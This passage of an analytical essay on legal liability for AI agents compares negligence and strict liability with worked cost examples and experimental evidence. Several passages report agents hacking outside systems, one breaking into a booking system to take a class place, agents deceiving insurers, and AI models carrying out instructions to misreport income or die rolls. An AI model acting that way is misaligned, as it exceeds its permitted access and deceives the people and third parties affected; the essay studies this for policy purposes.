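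The proposal is much easier to apply to civil claims than to crimes. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a murder case, the US Supreme Court held that it was unconstitutional to instruct jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because jurors might have thought this relieved the prosecution of its duty to prove intent. A legislature could create a new offence that requires only recklessness or negligence, but where an existing offence requires intent, a prosecutor could not use a presumption about an agent's intentions to avoid proving it.

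Ramakrishnan also concentrates on civil liability, but would keep it tied to the developer's own carelessness. Negligence law has gaps partly because people can already sue someone who deliberately causes them financial loss, emotional injury or imprisonment. Ramakrishnan would widen the duty of care so that a developer must take reasonable steps to stop its models from doing things that would be intentional wrongs if a person did them. An insurer deceived by a model could then sue the developer that carelessly released it.

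This would not expose developers to claims for every financial loss their models cause. If an agent misread an inspection record and gave an insurer the wrong date, that would look like an ordinary mistake, whereas reporting an inspection despite having a record that none had taken place would look like fraud. Courts would have to decide less obvious cases. The agent's logs could help, although a model's written reasoning does not always show why it produced an answer.

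The wider duty would reduce the repair company's reason to prefer the agent but might not remove it. Suppose courts applied the duty to deployers as well, and the insurers could prove that the company's carelessness caused a quarter of their $40,000 in losses. The company would pay $10,000, leaving $30,000 unpaid, compared with $10,000 unpaid when the clerks lied. Using the agent would then save the company $20,000 in liability instead of $30,000. That saving would remain because an employer can be liable for an employee's fraud even if it supervised the employee well, whereas under Ramakrishnan's rule a careful company would pay nothing.

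### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a more direct response to hacking by AI agents. Hawley announced plans for the bill on 29 September 2026, and Graham (2026) reported two days later in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it. The bill would create civil and criminal liability for developers and deployers. The politics are difficult because President Trump and many Republicans want to limit regulation to compete with China.

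According to Roll Call, developers would be liable for reckless design and deployers for reckless deployment. Stanciuc instead describes the test for developers as whether they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. If a developer never considered that its model might break into outside systems, a court could find its limits unreasonable but might not find it reckless, because the developer had not consciously ignored the risk.

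A recklessness test would also treat deployers differently depending on what they knew. If the repair company's supplier warns it that the agent has broken into other companies' systems, and the company still gives the agent unrestricted internet access, that could well be reckless. A company that bought the same agent without asking about its record might escape liability, so the test could give companies a reason not to ask. Courts can limit this by treating people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as if they knew it, but that does not cover a company that never thought to ask.

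The bill would therefore probably help most with well-informed companies such as OpenAI. It would not make a deployer liable in the same way as an employer, which may have to pay for an employee's deliberate wrong even if it was not reckless itself. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help the insurers in the fraud example or someone an agent falsely reported to the police.

Roll Call reports that the bill would also make clear that criminal hacking penalties apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. This would change little for those users, because ordering an agent to hack someone is already a crime. The change would be much larger if companies could be prosecuted for hacking that nobody at the company wanted.

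### Recklessness, supervision and fair punishment

Existing civil law may cover some of these cases. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive at the software company Ivanti, compares a careless developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner is responsible for the unlocked cage even without wanting the tiger to hurt anyone. A victim could similarly argue that a company failed to supervise its agent, without proving that the company wanted the harm. California's allegations about missed warnings support this argument. The victim would still have to prove what the company did wrong and that the law covers the loss.

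Criminal law can also punish people for harm they did not intend. A driver who kills someone through extreme carelessness may be guilty of manslaughter. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in a food warehouse. John Park had delegated the cleaning, but he had received an official warning and had the authority to fix the problem. A developer that has lost control of its agents many times is in a somewhat similar position.

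But Park's fine was only $250, and hacking offences can lead to years in prison. It would be unfair to imprison an engineer for something no one could reasonably have foreseen. It would also deter little, because people cannot guard against a risk they have no way of knowing about. The concern is weaker when the defendant is a company, which cannot go to prison, and weaker still when the company had clear warnings. This favours reserving prison for people who intended the crime or consciously ignored a serious risk of it, and using damages or civil penalties in other cases.

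Harsh penalties could also lead companies to test less for dangerous behaviour, write less down or report less of what they find. OpenAI was running its test to find out how capable its models were at hacking, and much of the evidence against it comes from its own disclosures. Other companies might disclose less if what they report could be used to convict them. But companies may not report incidents promptly or fully if the choice is left to them. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI announced its part in it, and California alleges that OpenAI has since refused to give investigators detailed information about its other incidents. A law could reduce penalties for companies that promptly report an incident and increase them for companies that hide one, while still making both pay for the damage.

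## Whether people and firms shift work to avoid blame: the evidence

A gap in liability affects who does the work only if people and firms respond to it. Economists and psychologists have studied how individuals respond in laboratory games where participants can hand a decision to another person or a machine. For firms, the best evidence comes from dangerous industries whose liability changed long before AI agents existed.

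### Delegating an unpopular decision

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people delegate decisions to escape punishment. They had 920 students in Zurich play versions of a four-player game. The first player could split 20 points equally, or take 9, give 9 to a second player and leave 1 each for the other two. In some versions, the first player could also leave this choice to the second player. In some versions, one of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

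First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points in punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose that split, the first player lost an average of 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Many first players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when somebody could punish them, compared with 17% when nobody could. Each percentage comes from about 35 first players, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

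Delegating also earned the most, with an expected 5.93 points against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The punishers did not become harsher towards those who delegated.

In another version, first players could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. If it did, they lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for making the unfair choice themselves. The die resembles an AI agent in that nobody can take anything from it. Delegating to the die cut the total punishment of the first two players by about a quarter, from 4.99 points to 3.66, whereas delegating to a person left it almost unchanged, at 5.27 points instead of 5.02. However, a firm has more control over its AI agent than a player has over a die, so people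 may judge the firm more severely.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, studied a situation closer to the choice between a clerk and an AI agent. In their experiment, 149 participants at a German university solved ten logic puzzles. Each participant then decided whether a stranger's payment would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another person for 76 participants and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The stranger could raise or cut the participant's earnings by up to €4.

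Strangers who lost money because of a wrong answer still gave participants an average of €0.85 when the mistake was the participant's own and €1.30 when it was the algorithm's. Delegating to a person made little difference, with averages of €0.73 for the participant's own mistake and €0.83 for the delegate's. This is weak evidence that machines deflect more blame than people do, because the result for the algorithm was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.041).

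Participants did not clearly take advantage of this leniency. They delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. Their decision depended mainly on how badly they thought they had done on the puzzles. A company that makes the same choice thousands of times, with legal advice, is more likely to notice that one option costs it less.

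Leniency may also depend on whether a person still makes the final decision. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), evaluators could give up some of their own pay to punish people who had acted selfishly on advice. They punished people who followed an AI model's advice about as much as those who followed a human's, although they held the human advisers more responsible than the AI. A clerk who follows bad advice from software may therefore get little leniency for having relied on it.

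### Asking for dishonest work

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people ask a machine to do for them. In the first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

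| How the participant instructed the program | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people ask for more money without spelling out the lie. A manager who gives an AI agent a sales target and leaves the method open is in a similar position. But nobody in the experiment faced a penalty for lying, so it is better evidence about conscience and self-image than about liability.

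A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. The researchers expected more people to delegate when they could give vague instructions, but about half delegated whichever way they had to instruct the machine. This suggests that vague instructions made cheating easier for people who used the machine but did not lead more people to use it.

The researchers also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both machines and human assistants. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines for more cheating in the die-roll task. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human assistants to declare 85.0%.

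The human and AI assistants differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, people did so about 40% of the time in the die-roll task and 25% in the tax task, compared with about 95% and 60% for the AI models. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, and current ones may behave differently. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each user's instructions. General reminders about honesty usually worked less well.

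The earlier example of a fraud needing ten employees assumed that each had a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. Most people in these experiments did not carry out a fully dishonest instruction, which suggests that refusal could be much more common. However, they gave up only a small bonus by refusing, whereas an employee might lose a job. The results support the claim that replacing people removes a source of resistance, but they are weaker evidence of how strong that resistance is in a real company.

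Delegation to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game where everyone may lose money if the group contributes too little to a common fund. Selfishness in that game can hurt the person who programs the agent, whereas the repair company does not share the neighbour's harm.

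### Who gets the blame that software cannot bear

Blame affects a firm's costs most directly when a jury divides fault among the parties. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. Each person judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% put some of the blame on the AI.

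The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again. They moved some of the system's share to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure.

Suppose jurors considering the neighbour's $100,000 loss at first put 50% of the fault on the repair company, 30% on its AI agent and 20% on the customer who relied on the advice. If a negligent clerk had given the advice, the company would have had to pay for the clerk's 30% as well as its own 50%, a total of $80,000. With an AI agent, the jurors have to reassign the 30%. If they split it equally between the company and the customer, and each party pays only for its own share of the fault, the company pays $65,000.

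The neighbour could lose much more if the jurors moved even a little of the blame to her, perhaps because she had no carbon monoxide alarm. Under the rule of contributory negligence, which a few American states still use, a victim who is 1% at fault recovers nothing. Many other states deny compensation only to victims who bear about half the fault or more.

Nguyen and colleagues did not run the same cases with a human employee in place of the AI system, so their experiment does not show how much an employer would save. Real jurors also discuss a case before deciding it. The researchers cite earlier work by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. That higher standard could offset some of the benefit a company gets from having software to blame.

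People may also blame an AI agent more when it chooses its own methods. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments about hacking banks. When one party set only a general goal, participants put more blame on the party that did the hacking, whether human or AI. In one scenario, an AI model told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks. Participants gave the person an average blame rating of 94 and the AI 25. A manager who sets a target and leaves the rest to an agent might therefore get less of the blame.

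Sometimes the opposite happens, and a person takes the blame for a machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Feier and colleagues describe the worry that humans will be blamed even for accidents they could not control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a system that relied on a bored person to catch its mistakes.

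A firm that worries about prosecution or bad publicity may therefore want to keep someone nominally in charge of its agents, but this protects it less against damages. If the repair company employs a clerk to approve the agent's answers and the clerk carelessly approves a dangerous one, the company is vicariously liable for the clerk's mistake. A company that wanted to avoid paying would do better to have an outside contractor approve the answers, or to tell customers to check the advice themselves.

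### Firms that moved dangerous work

The experiments involve small sums, whereas a company deciding whether to replace a department has much more at stake. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied whether American firms reorganised to escape liability for hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. A small company may have closed, or have little money left, by the time its former workers fall ill and sue. A large company can therefore reduce its liability by leaving the dangerous part of its production to a small one.

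In a statistical analysis of how many small firms entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, Ringleb and Wiggins linked the changes in risky sectors to new liability rules in the early 1970s. *Liability and organizational choice* quotes their estimate that the incentive to evade liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20%. If so, about one small corporation in six existed because of that incentive. The estimate seems very high, and other changes could account for part of it. For example, Congress passed a major workplace safety law in 1970, which may have been harder for large firms to comply with.

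Later evidence is less clear about whether the number of small firms grew. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental pollution in American states that introduced strict liability for polluters at different times. It finds that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, after allowing for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted the rule. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but dangerous work could have moved to existing small firms without increasing their number.

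Large oil companies took on a larger share of crude oil shipping after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons off Alaska in 1989, even though liability for spills increased. Congress raised the basic federal liability limit from $250,000 to $10 million in 1990, and most coastal states allowed unlimited liability. According to *Liability and organizational choice*, the major companies' share of crude oil shipped between American ports rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990 and 66.7% in 1996. Industry observers had predicted that these companies would hand their shipping to small operators with old ships and few assets.

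The study compares the United States with Britain, where liability did not change in the same way. Between 1989 and 1990, the major companies' domestic tanker shipments rose by 114% in the United States and by 12% in Britain. The British increase had disappeared by 1991. Pipelines and railways carried about as much American oil as before, so a switch to other transport doesn't explain the result.

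The timing is a little puzzling, because the majors' share more than doubled during 1990, but the federal law passed only in August of that year. The majors may have started to reorganise soon after the spill. Their share of the American tanker fleet stayed at around 30% until 1992 and reached 42% in 1996, so the change in who owned the ships was slower and smaller than the change in who operated them.

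*Liability and organizational choice* uses a numerical example to explain why higher liability can lead a company to do work itself instead of contracting it out. An accident does $1,000 of damage, and a contractor has only $500. The company cannot observe how careful the contractor is, and the contractor takes less care because it cannot lose more than it owns. If courts never make the company pay the rest of the damage, contracting out is cheaper. But if the company expects to pay the rest in more than 70% of accidents, it does better to do the work itself and take more care. When the damage doubles to $2,000, that threshold falls to about 57%.

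Comparing the two industries suggests that the effect of liability depends on whether a company can escape it by contracting out the work. A company that contracted out a process causing slow-developing diseases could hope that nobody would trace the harm back to it, or that the contractor would be gone by the time the diseases appeared. A major oil company could expect victims, courts and the public to pursue it for a large spill. The study cannot separate the effect of larger damages from that of a greater chance of having to pay for a contractor's spill, because both increased at about the same time.

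Raising liability only for work done by a firm's own employees would probably encourage the firm to replace them with AI agents, whereas raising it for all work done on the firm's behalf might discourage this. Evidence about contractors is an imperfect guide, though, because how carefully an AI agent works depends on its design and how the firm uses it, not on what it stands to lose.

### Liability compared with taxes

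A firm that responds to liability may respond more strongly to other costs. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue that the United States taxes labour too heavily and capital too lightly, which encourages too much automation. They estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best one in their model would raise employment by about 4%.

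Brown, describing a later brief by the same economists, gives average tax rates of 25% on labour over recent decades and 5% on capital, including equipment and software, in the 2000s and 2010s. In a summary of the original paper, Acemoglu and colleagues put the effective tax on labour above 28.5%. Capital is taxed less than labour partly because "bonus depreciation" lets firms deduct much of the cost of new equipment immediately. Congress made a full immediate deduction permanent for most equipment in 2025, so this advantage remains.

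ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, says the economists are wrong about both the relative taxes and the effect of automation on employment. It argues that taxing machinery more heavily would slow wage growth.

In the claims office example, if tax takes a quarter of the $8 that a clerk costs per decision, it adds $2 to each decision. The agent's price also includes some tax, such as the tax on the developer's staff, so the agent's tax advantage is probably less than $2. Under the earlier estimates, the company pays for a fifth of the harm from the clerk's errors and 6% of the harm from the agent's. Making it pay for a fifth of the agent's harm would add 84 cents to the cost of each decision, and making it pay for all of that harm would add $5.64. On these rough figures, tax may well matter more than the difference between the rules for clerks and agents, but less than the total harm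 the company doesn't pay for.

These figures are based on the assumption that the agent is very dangerous and does $6 of harm to outsiders per decision. If it did six cents of harm, full liability would add less than six cents to its cost per decision, and the tax difference would matter far more. Liability is therefore most likely to influence replacement in work that can seriously hurt outsiders, such as driving or advising on gas appliances, and probably has little effect on who drafts a company's internal memos.

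### The effect on AI agents

None of these studies measures whether firms use more AI agents when they expect to pay for less of the harm. The oil industry provides good evidence that liability can change who does dangerous work, but the effect could be larger or smaller for AI agents. Oil companies chose between two groups of ship operators that did much the same job at similar cost, while an AI agent may be much cheaper than a clerk and make different mistakes.

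Liability may also slow the use of agents. The cases against Air Canada and Workday give managers reason to be cautious, and some may cite legal risk when asked why they have not deployed an agent. Such answers are hard to interpret, because a manager may be worried about privacy or copyright rather than injuries to outsiders. A firm can also fear an unfamiliar kind of lawsuit and still expect to pay less overall than it did for its employees' mistakes.

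California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare how quickly firms in California and other states replace staff with agents, both in work that can injure outsiders and in work that cannot. If replacement slowed only in California, and only in work that can injure outsiders, that would suggest liability was the reason. But the law bars only one defence, and AI agents are improving so fast that its effect might be hard to detect.

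For now, an assessor can treat a dollar of expected liability like a dollar of any other cost, then check how much the answer depends on that assumption. Managers may overlook liability, as participants in the puzzle experiment seem to have overlooked the leniency towards machines, or they may fear it more than the expected cost justifies. Liability is more likely to determine whether a firm uses a person or a machine when the two cost nearly the same to run.

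## Choosing between negligence and strict liability

A legislature that wants firms to pay for more of the harm their AI agents cause can make carelessness easier to prove, or it can stop requiring victims to prove it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between strict liability and negligence as a core dispute about agents. One of its examples comes from Australia, where someone told an AI agent to find them a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The person who lost the place would have to prove carelessness to win compensation under a negligence rule, but not under strict liability.

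### How each rule affects care and activity

Shavell's 1980 paper compares the two rules mathematically, and a simplified version of the model is enough to show the main result. Let *z* be the level of an activity, such as the number of claims a company decides in a year. Let *u(z)* be its value to the company and its customers after ordinary running costs. The company spends *x* on care each time. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as the company spends more, and an accident causes a loss of *L*. The expected harm each time is *p(x)L*, which the earlier test wrote as *h*. The net value to society is:

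*u(z) − z(x + p(x)L)*

The best level of care, *d*, minimizes *x + p(x)L*. Beyond *d*, another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. The company should then expand until one more decision is worth only *d + p(d)L*, the cost of care plus the remaining expected harm.

Under strict liability, the company pays for both care and harm. Its profit therefore reflects the same costs as society's welfare, so it chooses the levels of care and activity that are best for society.

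Now suppose the rule is negligence and courts require the company to spend *d* on care for each decision. If it spends less, it has to pay for its accidents, and each decision costs it at least *d + p(d)L*. If it spends *d*, each decision costs it only *d*. It therefore takes due care, but it keeps expanding until one more decision is worth only *d*. Because it ignores *p(d)L*, the expected harm that remains after due care, it makes too many decisions.

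If reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties, companies that make or use them have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. Hawthorne raises this problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*.

Shavell mentions two ways to improve a negligence rule. Courts could demand more care than *d*, because the extra expense would prevent some harm and also discourage some activity. Or the state could tax each decision *p(d)L*, which would bring the volume down to the right level, although the money would go to the state rather than the victims.

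Strict liability can also work badly when victims affect the risk. If drivers pay for every accident in which the pedestrian was careful, pedestrians will be careful but will walk too much. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives, so the better rule depends on whose activity matters more. The neighbour upstairs can reasonably buy a carbon monoxide alarm, and she would still have a reason to do so if carelessness reduced her compensation. But nobody wants her to spend less time at home, so for people in her position the company's activity matters much more than their own.

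Shavell's model leaves out the cost of the legal system and assumes that courts can tell how careful the company was. Both simplifications matter a good deal for AI agents.

### Monitoring and volume at the claims office

Suppose the company can replace the human reviewer in the earlier example with monitoring that costs $1 a decision and cuts the agent's errors from three in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The expected harm falls from $6 a decision to $1. The total cost to society is then $8, with $6 to run the agent, $1 for monitoring and $1 of remaining harm. The clerk's total cost is $10, so the monitored agent is the best choice.

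The monitoring costs $1 and prevents $5 of harm, so a court would find the company negligent if it didn't monitor. The company monitors and pays $7 a decision, but not the remaining $1 of harm, because it took reasonable care. It will use the agent for any decision worth more than $7, including those worth between $7 and $8, which cost society more than they are worth. Routine phone checks on boilers that seem to be working might fall into this range. Strict liability would raise the company's cost to $8, so it would stop using the agent for these decisions.

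Suppose 10,000 decisions a year are worth more than $8, and another 2,000 are worth between $7 and $8, or $7.50 on average. Under negligence, the company makes all 12,000. The last 2,000 waste an average of 50 cents each, or $1,000 a year in total. The neighbours bear $12,000 of uncompensated harm, most of it from decisions that were worth making.

On these numbers, strict liability could cost more than it saves. At Justia's rate, 46 cents of each dollar reaches victims, so getting $10,000 to the people harmed by the worthwhile decisions would take about $11,700 in fees and expenses, to avoid $1,000 of waste. The gap may be smaller, because claims should be cheaper to settle when nobody has to argue about fault, and negligence claims cost money too, even when victims lose. People who think the neighbours deserve compensation even when the decision was worthwhile may also accept the expense.

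The waste grows faster than the harm that remains after reasonable care. If that harm were $3 per decision instead of $1, and there were still 2,000 decisions in each one-dollar range of value, the company would make 6,000 wasteful decisions at an average cost to society of $1.50 each. The total would be $9,000, nine times as much. Activity levels are therefore a much stronger reason for strict liability when an agent remains dangerous after its deployer has taken every reasonable precaution.

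### When courts cannot observe the monitoring

A negligence rule can require monitoring only if courts can tell whether it took place. The company might buy monitoring software but set it so loosely that it flags almost nothing. It could then show the court an invoice and a written policy, and the neighbour would have trouble proving that the software did no good.

If victims can never prove that the company failed to monitor the agent, the company saves $1 a decision by not monitoring and pays nothing for the extra harm. The agent then costs the company $6 a decision, but the cost to society rises from $8 to $12.

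Victims don't have to win every time to prevent this. Monitoring would have stopped five of every six errors, so a victim who proves that it was missing can also show that it would probably have prevented her injury. If all victims sue, the company expects to pay $6 times their chance of proving that it was careless. Monitoring is worth its $1 cost if that chance exceeds one in six. If the chance is only one in ten, the unmonitored agent costs the company $6.60 and the monitored one $7, so the company skips the monitoring.

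Under strict liability, the court does not need to know about the monitoring. The company pays for the errors whether or not it monitors, so it compares $8 with $12 and chooses to monitor. Over the 10,000 worthwhile decisions, monitoring saves society $40,000 a year compared with an unmonitored agent, well above the $11,700 of legal expenses. In this example, the difficulty of proving carelessness is a far better argument for strict liability than the volume of decisions.

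Strict liability still depends on victims realising who harmed them. If only one in five sues, the company expects to pay $7.20 a decision with or without monitoring, so it has no financial reason to monitor. Negligence would do worse, because the same one in five would have to prove carelessness in more than five cases out of six before monitoring saved the company money.

Courts may also ignore some aspects of care that they could observe. According to an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, courts ask whether a driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the benefits of an SUV over a lighter sedan justified the extra danger to other people. The essay predicts that courts will be similarly narrow with AI companies, asking whether they used established safety practices but not whether they should have built a system with particular features at all. A court that took this approach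 would not ask whether a firm should have kept its clerks. Under strict liability, the firm would have to weigh the extra danger itself.

### The effect on the choice between clerk and agent

Applying strict liability only to AI agents would not make the law neutral, because companies do not pay for all of the harm their employees cause. Under the earlier assumption, 60% of the $2 of harm from the clerk's errors comes from carelessness. If every victim of carelessness recovers in full, the company pays $1.20 and leaves 80 cents unpaid, so the clerk costs it $9.20 a decision.

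The table compares this with three rules for the agent, assuming that everyone with a valid claim recovers in full.

| Rule for the agent | Does the company monitor? | Agent's cost to the company | Agent's cost to society | Machine's liability advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and courts can observe monitoring | Yes | $7.00 | $8.00 | $0.20 |
| Negligence, and courts cannot observe monitoring | No | $6.00 | $12.00 | $5.20 |
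| Strict liability | Yes | $8.00 | $8.00 | −$0.80 |

The company chooses the agent under all three rules, and that choice is a mistake only when courts cannot observe the monitoring. When they can, strict liability favours the clerk by 80 cents, and negligence is closer to neutral. The bias under strict liability does no harm here because the agent is so much better, but it could lead a company to keep the clerk when an agent would be slightly better.

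An assessor should find out how well victims can prove carelessness before recommending strict liability. Where deployers keep reliable monitoring records and courts can get them, strict liability may add little.

### Arguments for strict liability

American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. A dangerous activity does not become safer because many people take it up. Under this requirement, a court that thought office AI agents were dangerous might still refuse to impose strict liability once most offices had them.

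The developers of the most powerful models fit the existing test more easily, since very few companies build them. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, because its consequences can be abnormally dangerous. If courts accept the comparison, they can impose strict liability without waiting for a legislature.

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability may be the best tool for governing AI. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Weil argues that liability can adapt to new technology without new legislation. Weil's forthcoming article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* proposes strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI.

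The punitive damages are meant for disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Suppose a flaw in a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the developer could pay only $10 billion. Ordinary damages would leave $90 billion unpaid, or an expected $90 million a year. Suppose the same flaw also has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a minor incident with $10 million of damage. If courts added $900 million in punitive damages for the minor incident, the developer would expect to pay the missing $90 million a year before any disaster happened.

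This would give developers a strong reason to fix the flaw, but courts would find it hard to calculate the award, since nobody can measure a one-in-1,000 risk of something that has never happened. American courts also usually require serious wrongdoing before they award punitive damages, a condition Weil would drop. And the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional, while this one would be 90 times the compensation.

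Weil's proposal is mainly about developers and extreme risks. It would affect the repair company only if the developer raised the price of its agent. A boiler-advice agent built on a less powerful model might not carry an extreme risk.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi would combine negligence with strict liability in a way that fits ordinary accidents better. Under their rule, a careless user pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears her own loss. If both took reasonable care, the manufacturer pays for the harm. This gives users and victims a reason to be careful and manufacturers a reason to invest in safer machines.

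At the claims office, the repair company would monitor its agent to avoid paying for the agent's errors, and the developer would pay for the remaining $1 of harm per decision. If the developer added that $1 to the price of each decision, the company's cost would be $8, the full cost of a decision including the harm. The company would then take due care and drop decisions worth less than $8.

This depends on how the developer charges. If it sells the agent for a flat annual fee, one more decision still costs the company only $7, so the extra cost may deter the company from buying the agent but will not reduce how much the company uses it. The rule also brings back the problem of proof, because a court has to decide whether the user was careful before it knows who should pay. But the neighbour is better off than under ordinary negligence, because if she was careful herself, either the company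 or the developer has to pay her.

### Negligence for safer machines

Abbott proposes reducing liability for safer machines. The supplier would have to prove that its computer was safer than a reasonable person at the same task. Courts would then judge the computer's mistakes under negligence instead of strict product liability.

Suppose a different agent costs $8.60 a decision, including monitoring, and makes one harmful error in 2,500. Its expected harm is 80 cents, so its total cost to society is $9.40, compared with $10 for the clerk. Under strict liability, the company bears the full $9.40. But the clerk costs the company only $9.20, because the company does not pay for the clerk's reasonable mistakes, so it keeps the clerk.

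Abbott's rule could correct this. A court would ask whether the agent's answer would have been careless if a person had given it. If such answers caused 60% of the harm, the company would pay 48 cents, either directly or through the supplier's price. The agent would then cost $9.08, and the company would switch.

The label "negligence" is a little misleading here, because the court would judge the machine's conduct, not the care its supplier took. A supplier could test its agent thoroughly and still have to pay when the agent gave an answer that would be careless if a person gave it. Ramakrishnan classes Abbott's later book and Diamantis's article as proposals that seem to favour negligence but amount to strict liability.

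The drawback is that the supplier has less reason to prevent errors that a reasonable person might also make, even though software might avoid them cheaply. Making the company pay for all of the clerk's harm would avoid this problem. The clerk would then cost the company $10, so it would choose the agent, which costs $9.40 under full strict liability.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, writes that far more scholars seem to favor strict liability, or something close to it, for AI. Ramakrishnan argues that most of their proposals predate today's general-purpose models and suit machines with one job, such as driving a car.

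A general-purpose model can help people do harm simply by being useful. Ramakrishnan imagines one that teaches programming so well that a beginner can break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. Another makes it much easier to send emails, and someone uses it to spread malware. A completely general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases merely because it released the model. Ramakrishnan thinks nearly all courts would reject this result.

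A developer does not receive all the benefits of its model. Most people who learn to program from it will do useful work, and much of the value will go to their employers and customers. If the developer has to pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, it may release too little. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence accounts for these benefits better, because a court can weigh them when deciding whether the developer acted reasonably.

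Shavell's model leaves this out, since *u(z)* includes only what the activity is worth to the people who carry it out or pay for it. Suppose each decision by the monitored claims agent gives outsiders a benefit of 60 cents, because the agent sometimes detects a dangerous boiler that nobody had complained about. The company should then make every decision worth more than $7.40 to itself and its customers. Under strict liability it makes only those worth more than $8, while under negligence it makes all those worth more than $7, which is closer to the ideal cutoff. If decisions are spread evenly across these values, negligence brings the number of decisions closer to the ideal whenever the outside benefit is more than half of the remaining harm.

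This argument is weaker for a deployer than for a developer. The repair company's customers pay for most of the value of its work, and a clerk might notice dangerous boilers too. If the clerk and the agent help outsiders equally, those benefits don't justify making the company pay less for the agent's errors than for the clerk's. A legislature could also limit strict liability to cases where an agent goes wrong during ordinary use, and keep negligence for cases where someone deliberately misuses a model. Both of Ramakrishnan's examples would then fall under negligence, and the boiler advice under strict liability.

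Insolvency, which Ramakrishnan discusses in connection with mass harm, can also favour negligence. Take the human reviewer who costs $1.50 a decision and catches half of the unmonitored agent's errors. Suppose the harm comes in rare disasters, and the company can pay for only a third of it. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $8 a decision without the reviewer and $8.50 with one, so it doesn't hire one. Under negligence, the company isn't liable for any errors if it hires the reviewer. If courts hold it liable for every error when it doesn't, it expects to pay $8 without the reviewer and $7.50 with one, so it hires one.

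Negligence works better here because a company that takes care avoids all liability, whereas under strict liability it avoids only part. But this advantage disappears if courts cannot tell whether anyone reviewed the answers. Compulsory insurance could also solve the problem under strict liability, if premiums depended on whether the company used a reviewer.

Strict liability may only partly address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Under negligence, evidence that a developer knew about a danger helps to prove carelessness. A strictly liable developer pays whether it knew or not, so it has more reason to find dangers and fix them. It may still prefer not to publish what it finds, because a victim has to connect her injury to the model and the developer's research might help her do so. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change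 in the liability rules can solve this, and wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating risks properly.

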